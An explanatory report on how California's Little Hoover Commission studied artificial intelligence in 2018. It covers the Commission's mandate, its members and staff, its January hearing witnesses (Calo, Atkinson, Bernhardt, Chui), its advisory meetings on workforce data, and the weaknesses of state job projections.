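# How the Little Hoover Commission Studied Artificial Intelligence in 2018: Hearing, Witnesses and Research

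## The Little Hoover Commission and the plan of its AI study

The Little Hoover Commission is an independent California state agency that studies how the state government works and advises the Governor and the Legislature on how to improve it. In 2018 the Commission studied what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for public services, how it might affect jobs, and whether the state government was ready for it. The Commission held one formal hearing and two less formal meetings, surveyed state agencies, and read hundreds of articles and white papers. In November 2018 it published its findings and ten recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for California* (the Roadmap).

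Industry Insider's *Little Hoover to Circle Back on AI in Government Report* describes the Commission's second report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and California State Government*, which appeared in December 2024 with nine recommendations. The two reports are easy to confuse in a search, but only the first came out of the 2018 study.

### Mandate and powers

The agency's full name is the Milton Marks "Little Hoover" Commission on California State Government Organization and Economy. California modeled it on the federal Hoover Commission. Its founding is usually dated to 1962. *Commission on California State Government Organization and Economy (Little Hoover Commission)*, a reference entry from the years when Nathan Shapell was chair, adds that the Legislature passed the founding law in 1961 and that work began the following spring. The entry also quotes the guarantee of the Commission's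 independence, under which no executive officer may direct it except over the spending of money that the Legislature has approved.

The Commission's statutory purpose is to promote "economy, efficiency, and improved service" in the executive branch. Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 8521* lists the means, which include cutting waste, merging or abolishing departments, creating new ones, and redefining what state officers do. AI policy does not obviously fit this mandate, because the effect of AI on private employment lies mostly outside the executive branch. That subject entered the study largely through the state agencies that forecast jobs and train workers. The list helps explain why the Roadmap relies so heavily on new state posts and a new commission as remedies.

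Under Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 8522*, the Commission may examine any executive department "on its own motion", without needing a request, and make recommendations whenever it sees fit. It cannot make anyone adopt them. It submits its reports to the Governor and Legislature for consideration, then supports any resulting bills as they go through the Legislature.

The Commission does have the power to compel evidence. *Government Code section 8541*, as published by Public.Law, lets it subpoena witnesses and documents, administer oaths, and secure "full cooperation" and access to records from every state department. The Roadmap mentions no subpoena in the AI study, and the July 2018 agency survey drew 25 replies from 84 agencies. A lack of legal authority therefore does not explain the gaps in what the Commission learned about state government.

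### Who ran the study

By law, the Commission has 13 members. Nine are members of the public, of whom the Governor appoints five, the Senate Rules Committee two and the Speaker of the Assembly two. The other four are two senators and two assemblymembers. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 8501*, at most five of the public members may belong to the same party, and the two legislators from each house must come from different parties. No party can therefore hold more than seven seats. Public members may not hold office in the state's executive branch, and California eBudget's *8780 Milton Marks Little Hoover Commission* notes that they are unpaid, so most have other jobs.

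The Roadmap names 12 members at the time of publication:

| Member | Party and home | Occupation or office |
|---|---|---|
| Pedro Nava, chair | Democrat, Santa Barbara | Government relations advisor; former assemblymember |
| Sean Varner, vice chair | Republican, Riverside | Managing partner of the law firm Varner & Brandt |
| David Beier | Democrat, San Francisco | Managing director of Bay City Capital; former senior officer of Genentech and Amgen |
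| Iveta Brigis | Democrat, Los Gatos | Program lead in people operations at Google |
| Cynthia Buiza | Declined to state, Los Angeles | Executive director of the California Immigrant Policy Center |
| Don Perata | Democrat, Orinda | Political consultant; former leader of the state Senate |
| Cathy Schwamberger | No party preference, Calistoga | Associate general counsel at State Farm, an insurer |
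| Janna Sidley | Democrat, Los Angeles | General counsel at the Port of Los Angeles |
| Anthony Cannella | Republican, Ceres | State senator |
| Richard Roth | Democrat, Riverside | State senator |
| Chad Mayes | Republican, Yucca Valley | Assemblymember |
| Bill Quirk | Democrat, Hayward | Assemblymember |

That makes seven Democrats, the legal maximum. Judging by the appointments, the thirteenth seat was one of the Governor's five. Joshua LaFarga and Helen Iris Torres served during part of the study but left before publication. Schwamberger joined in April 2018, and Buiza joined in October, after the last of the three public sessions.

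A subcommittee of Beier, Brigis and Varner led the work, with Beier as chair. Beier, of the investment firm Bay City Capital, had earlier been counsel to the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives. Since 2014, Brigis had run a Google program that shares the company's data-driven personnel practices with other employers. Varner's legal practice covered mergers, finance and real estate. None of the three biographies mentions technical work in AI, so the subcommittee depended on its witnesses and staff for technical expertise.

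The study had a small staff. Tamar Foster was the project manager, Julissa de Gonzalez and Imran Majid were research analysts, and Jeanne R. Wolfe was acting executive director. The Roadmap also thanks Mark Johnson, a graduate student intern. The Commission normally completes four to five comprehensive reviews a year, according to California eBudget.

### The question

The Roadmap describes "a fierce race" among governments to prepare for smarter machines and asks the question the Commission set out to answer: "Where is California in that race?"

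The question assumes there is a race and concerns California's position in it. The answer depends on whom California is compared with and what counts as being ahead. The Roadmap's foreign examples are mostly plans and spending pledges: €20 billion in European research and innovation by the end of 2020, €1.5 billion in France over five years, and the equivalent of $2 billion in South Korea by 2022. Its examples from American states include Indiana's task force on the future of work and the one Vermont set up in May 2018 to study AI. Most of this shows who had started organizing. It is much weaker evidence of whose public services or workers had benefited, and in 2018 it was probably too early to have such evidence.

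The Roadmap also sets out four decisions for the state that are relevant whether or not there is a race: how to support AI research and responsible use, improve public services with AI, build a system of lifelong education and training, and protect privacy, transparency and accountability.

### What the Commission meant by AI

The Roadmap defines AI as a quality of any computer program that can "sense, reason, act and adapt like humans," but it doesn't keep to this definition. The next lines accept that some AI programs never learn, such as an autopilot that can land an airplane, and a little later the Roadmap requires only a near-humanlike ability to sense, reason *or* act. Its note for the definition cites a post on the website Towards Data Science.

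The Commission wrote to Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, to ask for a firmer definition of AI. In *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*, Calo (2018) replied that no consensus definition exists and that AI is best understood as a set of techniques for using machines to approximate some aspect of human or animal cognition.

The Roadmap defines machine learning as a set of techniques that let a program improve as it takes in new data, either with human training (supervised) or without it (unsupervised). Examples include spam filters and search engines. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that passes large amounts of data through neural networks, which are algorithms loosely modeled on the brain, and produces answers as probabilities.

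Narrow AI, also called weak AI, performs in a humanlike way on a particular task, such as reading an x-ray or helping a car avoid a collision. The Roadmap defines general or strong AI as a "smarter-than-human system" that works across many areas of thought and action, and takes its examples from films (HAL in *2001* and Skynet in *The Terminator*). A legislative background paper, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Identifying the Promises and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), requires only a humanlike ability to adapt to different tasks and to carry knowledge from one to another. The Roadmap's estimate that general AI is "several decades away or more" therefore refers to AI beyond human level. The estimate reflects what the Commission expected in 2018 and is not a current forecast.

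Automation is an older and broader idea than AI. The Roadmap defines it as replacing repetitive physical or mental tasks with purpose-designed technology, and treats AI as extending automation to more complex sensing, reasoning and acting. A job consists of many tasks, so a machine can take over some of them without eliminating the job. Much of the disagreement about employment among the Commission's witnesses is over how large that share will be.

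### Timeline, and the number of hearings

The study ran for about eleven months. The dates below come mainly from the Roadmap's text and endnotes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 28, 2017 | Earliest date on which the endnotes record someone consulting a web source, a state prison department fact sheet on risk assessment |
| January 25, 2018 | Formal hearing at the State Capitol |
| March 6 and 20 | Two hearings on AI and automation by committees of the Legislature |
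| May 24 | First advisory committee meeting, on labor data and the workforce |
| July | Survey of 84 state agencies |
| August 23 | Second advisory committee meeting |
| November 27 | Date of the chair's letter that opens the report |

YubaNet (2018) carried a notice of the publication a day later, on November 28. In it, Nava answered the study's question by saying that California "isn't truly engaged in the race."

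According to the Roadmap, the Commission held one hearing on AI, in January, and the sessions in May and August were advisory committee meetings. Several accounts give the impression that the Commission held a series of hearings.

The mistake of calling the May session a hearing can be traced to the Commission's plans in January. The background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the Commission had announced a series of hearings and roundtables. A USC press advisory, *State public hearing to focus on the benefits, concerns of artificial intelligence* (2018), accordingly called the January session the "first hearing." The trade press was still using the word in May. Techwire wrote of "this week's hearing" in an article that also said the AI subcommittee would *meet* with agencies and labor representatives. Industry Insider's *At Hoover Hearing, Data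 and Labor Emerge as Keys to AI Growth* has "hearing" in its headline but "informational meeting" in its text.

In April 2019, a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 459* (2019), described the process as including "both public hearings and roundtables." The analysis reuses whole passages of the committee's 2018 background paper. I can only guess how it was drafted, but the wording probably comes from the January plan rather than a count of what took place.

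Evidence from the January hearing is easier to check than evidence from the May and August advisory committee meetings. In January, invited witnesses testified before the commissioners, and at least some filed written statements. The Roadmap's endnotes cite written testimony from that hearing only. For May and August, they cite remarks made at an advisory committee meeting.

### The Legislature's hearings in March 2018

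Legislative committees were asking similar questions at the same time. On March 6, the Assembly's privacy committee and its Select Committee on Emerging Technologies and Innovation held a joint hearing under Assemblymember Ed Chau. The hearing was meant as a first look at what the term AI covers, the technology's potential benefits and risks, and how to balance regulation against freedom to innovate.

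The March agenda, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Identifying the promises and challenges of artificial intelligence* (2018), lists 12 witnesses from business, labor, government, research and civil liberties groups. Three of those listed were among the ten people whom the Roadmap later named as "top experts": Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank; the business school professor Olaf Groth; and Lenny Mendonca of the nonprofit California Forward. Atkinson had already testified to the Commission in January.

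The Roadmap directly uses evidence from two of the March 6 witnesses. Matt Cagle, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union, said police in Fresno had used a product called Beware, which gave residents color-coded threat levels based on their social media posts and commercial records. Cagle also said police in San Jose had used social media surveillance on Asian, Muslim and Sikh protesters. Sara Flocks of the California Labor Federation argued that counting lost jobs misses part of the harm, because a trucker whose union job disappears may well find other work, but as a low-paid, temporary, part-time gig worker.

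The privacy lobbyist Samantha Corbin also testified that day. She warned that existing laws on privacy, security and human research were outdated and left a lifetime of personal data largely unprotected (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The Roadmap covers privacy at some length but does not cite her.

The Senate and Assembly labor committees held the second legislative hearing jointly on March 20. Senator Steven Bradford called it to examine how AI, automation and changes in the structure of work were affecting California's workers and industries. One witness was David Weil, dean of the Heller School at Brandeis University and a former head of the federal Wage and Hour Division. He believed states had to act on workplace policy because federal direction was absent.

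The Commission made much less use of this hearing. The Roadmap gives it one sentence and quotes none of its witnesses. On the same day, the Commission's staff learned from a research specialist at the Employment Development Department, which produces California's job projections, that the department had no separate unit to work out why particular occupations in the state had changed.

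## The January 2018 hearing and its witnesses

The hearing took place on Thursday, January 25, in Room 437 of the State Capitol. A background paper from the California State Assembly gives the hearing's title as "Artificial Intelligence: Applications and Implications." Noone's preview, *AI on Tomorrow's Agenda for Hoover Commission*, listed four panels followed by public comment.

| Panel | Witnesses | Subject |
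|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael Chui, McKinsey Global Institute; a speaker from California Forward | How new technology disrupts occupations |
| 2 | Ryan Calo, University of Washington | Policy questions and the need for in-house expertise |
| 3 | Annette Bernhardt, UC Berkeley; Robert Atkinson, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | Pros and cons of automation; government's role in supporting AI |
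| 4 | Eric Rice and Milind Tambe, University of Southern California (USC) | AI and difficult social problems |

The speaker from California Forward was probably its co-chair, Mendonca, who was also on the agenda for the Assembly's March hearing. However, Noone does not name the speaker, and the Little Hoover Commission's Roadmap cites no testimony from the organization.

None of the four panels included a union or state agency. Bernhardt, who ran a research program on low-wage work, came closest to representing workers' interests. Union representatives gave evidence at the advisory committee meeting in May.

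### The questions sent to Calo

Calo's written testimony consists of eight numbered questions with his answers. The Commission evidently wrote the questions, since they include instructions ("Please describe") and suggest examples for him to discuss.

Some of the questions also suggested an answer. In the fifth, the Commission asked about "investment and procurement opportunities." In the seventh, it asked Calo to explain why in-house technical expertise, "such as a commission or agency," is important and what such an organization would do. His two main recommendations, on state purchasing and an expert commission, were therefore partly responses to these questions. He had already argued for a commission in a paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Little Hoover Commission may have written the seventh question with that paper in mind.

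It is less clear whether other witnesses received written questions. Atkinson and Bernhardt both submitted essays with no numbered questions. Atkinson's cover page lists the event as a hearing on "Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence," so his invitation probably included at least a topic.

### Chui on redeployment

Chui was a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The Roadmap quotes him as saying that the problem was "not about mass unemployment but mass redeployment." He said that machines would be able to do a significant number of the activities in everyone's job, and that the question was whether people could move from their current work to the work they would need to do in future.

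According to Industry Insider's *AI in Government*, a McKinsey representative, presumably Chui, said that perhaps 15 percent of work might be automated within the next couple of decades. The article then considers what would happen if 15 percent of *workers* lost their jobs, which would be much worse. If machines took over 15 percent of the tasks in every job, employers could change what people did, cut their hours or cut staff, and the percentage alone does not show which they would choose.

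McKinsey's research also influenced the third panel. Bernhardt took her main estimates from two of its 2017 studies. Atkinson based his own estimate of jobs at risk partly on an article Chui had co-written, and he supported his argument about productivity with a 2011 McKinsey report Mendonca had co-written. These witnesses agreed that mass unemployment was unlikely, but their assessments were not fully independent.

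### Calo on purchasing and expertise

Calo divided AI policy into five areas:

- justice and equity
- use of force
- safety and certification
- privacy and power
- taxation and displacement of labor

He declined to rank them. He thought the state should first acquire expertise and hear from the people affected, especially the most vulnerable. Without expertise, officials would have to take other people's word for what the technology could do.

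Calo thought the state could use its purchasing to influence AI before passing any new laws. California buys enough to put pressure on the market, and it can write privacy and security requirements into its contracts. He argued that the state should examine the values and risks involved before buying any AI-powered product, including whether the product was suitable for criminal justice, health or welfare. He also wanted the state to prevent its courts from being used to retaliate against journalists, nonprofits and academics who tested algorithms.

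New laws would probably come later, and the obvious first subjects would be safety certification and taxation. A robot that replaces a worker pays no income tax, and its owner may be able to deduct its depreciation, so automation could leave the state short of revenue.

Calo argued for a single expert commission mainly because of cost and recruitment. Understanding AI's effects takes people with varied training, and hiring a separate group for every agency would be too expensive. AI specialists also had attractive offers from companies and universities, and Calo thought a "California Robotics Commission" would appeal to them more than a technology post inside a particular agency.

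The commission Calo proposed would not make rules, at least at first. It might help San Francisco decide what to do about delivery robots on sidewalks, advise the Department of Motor Vehicles on driverless trucks, or file briefs to help judges with AI cases. Calo did not estimate its cost. He also did not explain what would happen if an agency ignored its advice, a serious gap in a plan for a body with no power to make rules.

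Calo went further when he spoke than in writing. Industry Insider quotes him as saying that California should not use these systems "in any aspect of government" until it understood them and could reconcile them with the procedures it owes its citizens. He complained that the systems either failed to do their job or let vendors hide behind trade secrets. He also saw possible benefits, since software that sends police into minority neighborhoods more often might instead help a department identify officers likely to use excessive force.

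Atkinson wanted the state to start sooner. He proposed hiring "10 really great AI people" under the state's chief information officer to look for easy uses of AI across the government. Both men wanted a small central group of experts, but Calo's would advise agencies from outside, while Atkinson's would help them use AI. Atkinson also proposed beginning with uses less politically sensitive than deciding who goes to jail, which narrowed his disagreement with Calo.

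### Atkinson's case against alarm

Atkinson predicted in his written statement, *Testimony of Robert D. Atkinson* (2018), that AI would raise productivity and incomes without causing above-average unemployment. He attributed the widespread fear of job losses to a "techno-panic" cycle.

ITIF had described this cycle in a 2015 report about privacy. At first people trust a new technology. Critics then warn of its dangers, and journalists, politicians, regulators and researchers spread the alarm because they have something to gain. Fear peaks and then fades as people use the technology and learn its limits. Atkinson thought that AI was still in the phase of rising panic. He argued that it was especially easy to fear because it could affect any occupation, few people understood it, and its name suggested a humanlike mind.

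The cycle describes how fear spreads, but a well-founded warning could spread the same way, so Atkinson's forecast has to rest on his economic argument.

Atkinson argued that when a company automates to cut its costs, competition makes it pass most of the savings on to customers as lower prices, and some goes to workers as higher wages. He held that people spend the extra money on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, and that this works the same way whether productivity grows by 1 percent a year or by 10.

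He cited McKinsey's finding that, between 1929 and 2009, rises in US productivity tended to precede rises in employment. He also pointed out that productivity had grown only about half as fast since the Great Recession as before it. If automation had caused the weak job growth of those years, productivity should have grown quickly.

Atkinson then disputed the most widely quoted estimate of the time. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk from automation. Atkinson thought this far too high, partly because it counted unlikely jobs such as fashion modeling. He also compared their risk scores with recent productivity growth and found a negative correlation of 0.26, meaning that the industries they rated as more exposed tended to have slower productivity growth. This is weak evidence against their forecast, because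 technology that hasn't arrived yet can't have raised productivity.

Atkinson's reply to the 47 percent figure is stronger where he accepts it for the sake of argument. If the same output needed only 53 percent of the labor after 20 years, the labor required would fall by about 3.1 percent a year, because 0.969 to the 20th power is roughly 0.53. He noted that productivity grew faster than that in the 1960s, when unemployment was very low.

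This comparison is reassuring only if displaced workers can move into jobs that machines can't do as well or as cheaply. Atkinson wrote that higher spending would create jobs unless AI could also do all the additional work. He thought it could not, because progress in computer chips was slowing and no hamburger restaurant would buy a supercomputer to flip burgers. He considered general AI about as likely to emerge in the next century as an asteroid is to destroy the Earth.

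ITIF estimated that at most about 8 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation by 2024. Atkinson thought no more than about 20 percent were likely to be automated over a decade or two. The 8 percent figure is hard to check even now that 2024 has passed, because a job can be at high risk without being automated.

Atkinson expected more people to have to change jobs, and he wanted the state to help them. Federal law requires states to let people collect unemployment insurance while they attend approved training, but he said few states told them so clearly. He blamed unemployment offices' incentive to hold down costs by getting people back to work quickly. He said California could tell workers about the training option as soon as they applied for benefits. One study he cited found that displaced workers who received information about training were 40 percent more likely to enroll. He also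 recommended predicting which applicants would stay unemployed for a long time and sending them to counseling early.

He opposed a universal basic income, meaning regular payments to every adult, because he thought it would discourage people from working. He also opposed state regulation of AI itself. He argued that any framework should be federal and that the rules should cover activities such as credit reporting, whatever kind of computer system a company used.

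### Bernhardt's case for acting early

In *Little Hoover Commission testimony on New Technologies and the Future of Work*, Bernhardt (2018) also doubted that large-scale automation was coming in the near or medium term. Like Atkinson, she thought the 47 percent estimate was misleading because it counted whole jobs instead of tasks. McKinsey's January 2017 study, which looked at tasks, estimated that fewer than 5 percent of US jobs were at risk. But it found that in at least 60 percent of occupations, machines could do more than 30 percent of the tasks.

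Bernhardt objected mainly that many of the automation forecasts measured only technical feasibility. Whether employers adopt a technology also depends on economic, social, political and organizational conditions, and adoption is often slower and less complete than feasibility suggests. She noted that people had been predicting the end of supermarket checkout clerks since the late 1990s, but little had changed so far. She did not see the outcome as fixed, because public policy could influence the pace and direction of adoption.

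She expected gradual changes in tasks and skills to affect more workers than large-scale automation would. In trucking, for example, self-driving vehicles threatened some long-distance drivers, but drivers of specialized freight looked fairly safe, and online shopping was likely to create many local delivery jobs. The number of driving jobs might therefore stay steady, but their quality might fall if companies hired the new drivers as independent contractors who used their own trucks and found work through an app.

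Bernhardt was also concerned that the losses could fall more heavily on women, immigrants and workers of color, who might depend more on the routine jobs that machines could take over. Automation could also remove the better jobs that people without a college degree can move up to, such as those in hospital laboratories and radiology. Employers were starting to use algorithms to hire, schedule and monitor staff, which had a clear potential for discrimination.

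Her policy options included warning before an employer introduces automating technology, compensation or early retirement for displaced workers, and strong labor standards that also protect independent contractors. She suggested public investment in infrastructure and care, and listed robot taxes as one way to pay for such policies. Her center was researching these areas. She did not estimate the policies' costs, and told the Commission that good tools for weighing the costs and benefits did not yet exist.

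Chui's position was between Atkinson's and Bernhardt's. Like Atkinson, he doubted that there would be mass unemployment. But he expected "redeployment" to affect most workers, as Bernhardt expected changes in tasks to do, and he did not assume that it would go smoothly. The three agreed much more about the number of jobs than about what the state should do.

Atkinson and Bernhardt disagree largely because he focuses on total employment and average income, while she focuses on the pay and conditions of particular workers. Both could be right if employment stays high while former truckers earn less. They conflict directly over Atkinson's claim that AI would raise incomes for "virtually all Americans." His evidence does not establish this, because prices could fall and average income could rise even if some groups suffered large losses.

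They also disagreed about how the state should respond to uncertainty. Atkinson told the commissioners to "go slower on regulation" because nobody knew where the technology was heading, according to Industry Insider. Bernhardt said the state should act while it could still influence the outcome, because economic research suggested that inequality would otherwise grow. They agreed on the need for training, but Bernhardt put more of the responsibility on employers. She said US employers invested less in on-the-job training than those in any other developed country.

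By late 2026 Atkinson's forecast on jobs had held up better than his forecast on general AI. HRD America (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, put US unemployment at 4.0 percent, close to the national rate given in a 2025 California State Senate hearing paper. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In Canada, however, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Atkinson had also expected machines to remain limited to separate, narrow skills. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed without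 help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Even Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many researchers, gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Atkinson's jobs forecast assumed that general AI was extremely remote, so low unemployment in 2026 gives it only limited support over the longer run.

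### HIV prevention among homeless youth

Rice and Tambe, co-directors of the USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, described a public health project that used an AI algorithm to select homeless young people likely to influence their peers. The project trained them to promote HIV prevention and spread information about it. If a program can train only a few people, its reach depends heavily on which ones it chooses.

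The Roadmap reports that, compared with traditional methods, this approach made homeless youth 2.2 times as likely to have taken an HIV test within the past six months. That is a large difference, and the jobs panels could not offer this kind of measured result with a comparison group.

The Roadmap bases the figure on the researchers' own testimony and cites no published study. It does not give the number of participants or the margin of error, and it does not explain how the project assigned people to the two approaches or what the "traditional methods" were. Without these details, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the algorithm and how much from differences between the groups. The figure also measures testing, which can lead to treatment, rather than infections prevented.

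The project was a fairly easy case for using AI in public services. A poor choice by the algorithm might waste a training place and leave some young people uninformed, but it would not send anyone to jail or cut off their benefits. The result therefore does little to address Calo's concerns about AI in courts and welfare offices.

### Comments from the California State University

The Commission also asked the California State University for comments, and ten of its campuses replied in a file dated January 23. A label in the file refers to a December 20, 2017, letter involving Nava, the chair. If that letter was the request, the Commission was gathering evidence about a week before the earliest research date in the Roadmap's endnotes.

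Several campuses mainly listed their experts, courses or research projects, while others asked for support. In Fullerton's reply, *Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, Gofman (2018) urged lawmakers to fund education in biometrics, the identification of people by traits such as face, voice and fingerprints. His campus was developing a certificate in the subject and hoped to offer it statewide. San Jose State said universities were training too few data scientists, and that doctors, social workers and managers also needed a basic knowledge of AI. It proposed campus business incubators run with private companies, and asked how California would pay for the investment.

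Erik Rolland, the business dean at Cal Poly Pomona, was more worried about jobs than Atkinson was. Rolland expected AI to reduce entry-level openings even in skilled professions, especially those that apply established rules, such as accounting and law. He also expected more temporary and freelance work, which would leave people without employer health care and retirement benefits. He proposed a stronger public safety net, which he thought would also encourage people to start businesses because they would lose less if they failed.

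Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, sent the Commission a study plan that raised questions the hearing had largely left open. He wrote that California had more than 130,000 truck drivers and could not expect enough of them to retrain as programmers. He asked whether taxpayers or the companies whose inventions displaced workers should pay for retraining. He also asked what schools should prepare students for if AI began to write its own code and make scientific discoveries. A state tax on AI might also lead companies to move their software out of California, since they can run it from anywhere.

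## The 2018 advisory meetings and the survey of state agencies

The Commission heard from state agencies and unions at its first advisory committee meeting, "The Future of Work, Automation and Workforce Data," held on May 24 at 925 L Street in Sacramento. According to the Commission's announcement, which Techwire quoted, participants would share information on labor data and its limitations, discuss how the workforce might change, and "brainstorm" about how the state could get better information for its planning.

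Beier led the discussion. Industry Insider quotes him saying the Commission had made "a conscious choice to include our friends from organized labor," because it would be short-sighted to study AI without looking at workers and the quality of their jobs. He acknowledged that nobody knew how many jobs AI would affect.

The participants did not agree on what AI was. Irena Asmundson, chief economist at the California Department of Finance, defined it as an algorithm or computer process that automates production or interactions, which would seem to include a supermarket's self-checkout machine. Sara Flocks, policy coordinator of the California Labor Federation, wanted to treat automation and AI separately. She associated automation with manual labor and a fixed body of data. She said AI uses much more data, which constantly changes, so a machine can learn to replace workers "in every industry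 and every occupation." A count of the jobs affected by AI would be very different depending on which definition was used.

### Why the state could not forecast AI's effect on jobs

California's job projections depend on federal methods. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections of national employment by industry and occupation. Its economists extend trends in current and past economic data under several assumptions. The Roadmap lists three: the business cycle will not change, broad social and demographic trends will continue, and labor supply will stay in balance with demand.

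Amar Mann, a supervisory economist in the BLS's western regional office, explained at the May meeting that the projections account for familiar kinds of automation, such as self-checkout and bank machines, but not for large, long-term changes in the labor force caused by increasingly capable machines.

The assumption about balance also limits the projections in a way the Roadmap does not discuss. Projections that assume roughly full employment can show the number of bookkeepers falling, but they cannot show AI causing mass unemployment.

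The Roadmap calls the Bureau of Labor Statistics' assumptions "arguably faulty," which is a little unfair. The bureau distinguishes a projection, which is a plausible scenario, from a forecast, which is a prediction, and warns that its methods "are not designed for extremely rapid structural change." California was relying on those methods to answer a question about sudden change.

Margo Gonzales and Paul Wessen of California's Employment Development Department (EDD) described the state's side of the process. EDD publishes two-year and ten-year projections for California and its regions, and it sends statistical reports to BLS every year. BLS does not impose strict methods for these reports, according to the Roadmap. But EDD prepares them with BLS software, so it adopts the software's built-in methods and assumptions.

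EDD also had trouble getting data. It collects some of its information through voluntary surveys of employers, and Mann said that many technology firms did not respond. Those firms probably included some of the earliest to use AI, so the results could easily leave out the first signs of change.

Anne Neville-Bonilla, director of the California Research Bureau, told Techwire after the meeting that California companies answered labor surveys at a significantly lower rate than those in Washington State. Neither the Roadmap nor the press report gives the rates, so it is hard to know how much data California was missing.

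Even the employers who responded did not tell the state about automation, because the surveys had no question about jobs lost or changed because of it. If an insurance company reports 40 fewer claims clerks than a year ago, EDD can record the decrease but can't tell whether the company bought new software, moved the work to another state or lost customers.

More responses and better questions would give the state a more accurate record of what had already happened, but they would not fix the projections. Economists who project from that record and assume gradual change will miss a sudden change, even if the record is perfect.

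Several people at the meeting thought that data from large companies that use AI, such as Google and Facebook, would improve the projections. Neville-Bonilla pointed out that companies had some of the missing data but were not sharing it, and that other data might not exist, such as records of how employers introduced AI and what happened to their workers and customers afterward.

The Roadmap estimates that AI could affect between 1 million and 11 million jobs in California. Without state data, the Commission got these numbers by applying national percentages to the 18,783,600 people employed in the state. An endnote cites two estimates that witnesses had discussed in January, McKinsey's 5 percent and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Five percent of California's jobs is about 940,000, which is close to the lower figure, but 47 percent is about 8.8 million, well below the upper figure of 11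 million.

The upper figure of 11 million matches the Roadmap's statement elsewhere that AI might change 60 percent of jobs. This seems to be a misreading of McKinsey's research. The 60 percent that Bernhardt had cited in January was a share of occupations, not workers, and some occupations employ far more people than others. The calculation also assumes that California has the same mix of jobs as the rest of the country.

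### Washington State and the community colleges

The Commission heard about two alternatives to the standard BLS approach. Gustavo Avilés, a manager at Washington State's Employment Security Department, said that his department had designed its own economic model instead of using the BLS software. The department tried to choose methods that best captured trends in particular industries, and it still met the BLS reporting requirements.

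The Roadmap does not show that Washington's projections were more accurate than California's, because it does not compare Washington's past projections with later outcomes or with California's projections. Washington also had a higher response rate, so any advantage might have come from its data rather than its model, in which case California would have gained little by copying the model.

Laura Coleman, statewide director of the community colleges' Centers of Excellence for Labor Market Research, described the second alternative, which already existed in California. The centers study which workers employers need, using their own economic modeling to adapt the state's projections. For new and changing industries, they also conduct point-in-time surveys and controlled interviews with employers. The Roadmap concludes that this gives the centers more accurate, up-to-date information about job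 trends, and notes that the Legislature would have to approve a larger role for them.

Targeted surveys are a sensible way to learn about a new industry because researchers can ask about the technology directly instead of waiting for a trend to appear in employment statistics. However, the surveys mainly show what employers need now or expect to need soon, and employers may know little more than economists about what AI will be able to do in ten years. The centers also started from the state's projections, so their work still relied partly on the BLS assumptions.

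The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has since changed its approach. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, used case studies of particular occupations to explain how the bureau takes AI into account. According to BLS slides, economists used published scores of each occupation's exposure to AI to decide which occupations to research. They then considered whether AI would make workers more productive, replace them, or increase demand for the people who support AI systems, and adjusted the projections conservatively. A BLS fact sheet lists computer, arts and design, business and legal work among the affected areas.

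The bureau now makes explicit judgments about AI, which answers part of Mann's concern. But its projections still start from historical trends, and states still adopt its view of how fast the economy changes. Oregon's long-term projections rest on assumptions about AI that may be right but are not findings. According to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, the projections assume that change will be gradual, as in the past, and that technology will displace workers more slowly than technologists expect.

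### The unions' evidence

At the May meeting, representatives of the California Nurses Association, the Teamsters, United Food and Commercial Workers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California discussed the possible harms of AI. The Roadmap gives a specific example from only one of them, Tia Orr, SEIU California's director of government affairs, and does not report what the others said about their own jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed Doug Bloch, the political director of Teamsters Joint Council 7, as a witness for the Assembly's March hearing.

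Orr described the failed launch of a new eligibility system for Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The state had designed the system to enroll people automatically, but it crashed on the first night and employees had to contact customers. Orr said the state needed to discuss what it was willing to automate and when to bring in a human. She also complained that there was "no incentive right now for good acting."

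The Roadmap does not date the launch or say how many people it affected. The example is an ordinary software failure, and nothing in Orr's account suggests that the system learned from data or made humanlike judgments. It is still relevant to AI because an agency that has cut staff, expecting a new system to replace them, may have nobody to take over when the system fails.

A crash is also relatively easy to deal with because everyone can see it. If a system kept running but wrongly rejected some applicants, employees might not know to step in. Orr's other proposals would help more with this kind of failure. According to Industry Insider, she wanted front-line workers to take part in planning before anyone designed an AI system, and to remain available afterward to correct its mistakes and deal with the most vulnerable people. She also wanted more data on AI, and observed that the best statistics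 usually appear after something has gone wrong.

The Roadmap puts Flocks's remarks from March and May next to each other, which makes them easy to confuse. In May, she spoke to the Commission about AI's ability to learn and replace workers across the economy. The Roadmap also cites that meeting as the source of labor representatives' concern that displacement could worsen income inequality. Flocks's best-known example, the union truck driver who ends up doing gig work, and her statement that "we really need to look at the quality of jobs" both come from her testimony to the Assembly on March 6.

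Flocks's two arguments also differ. The truck driver's case is about job quality, which was Bernhardt's concern too. Her argument in May was much broader. She suggested that AI might leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into, but neither the Roadmap nor the press report gives any figures from her to support this.

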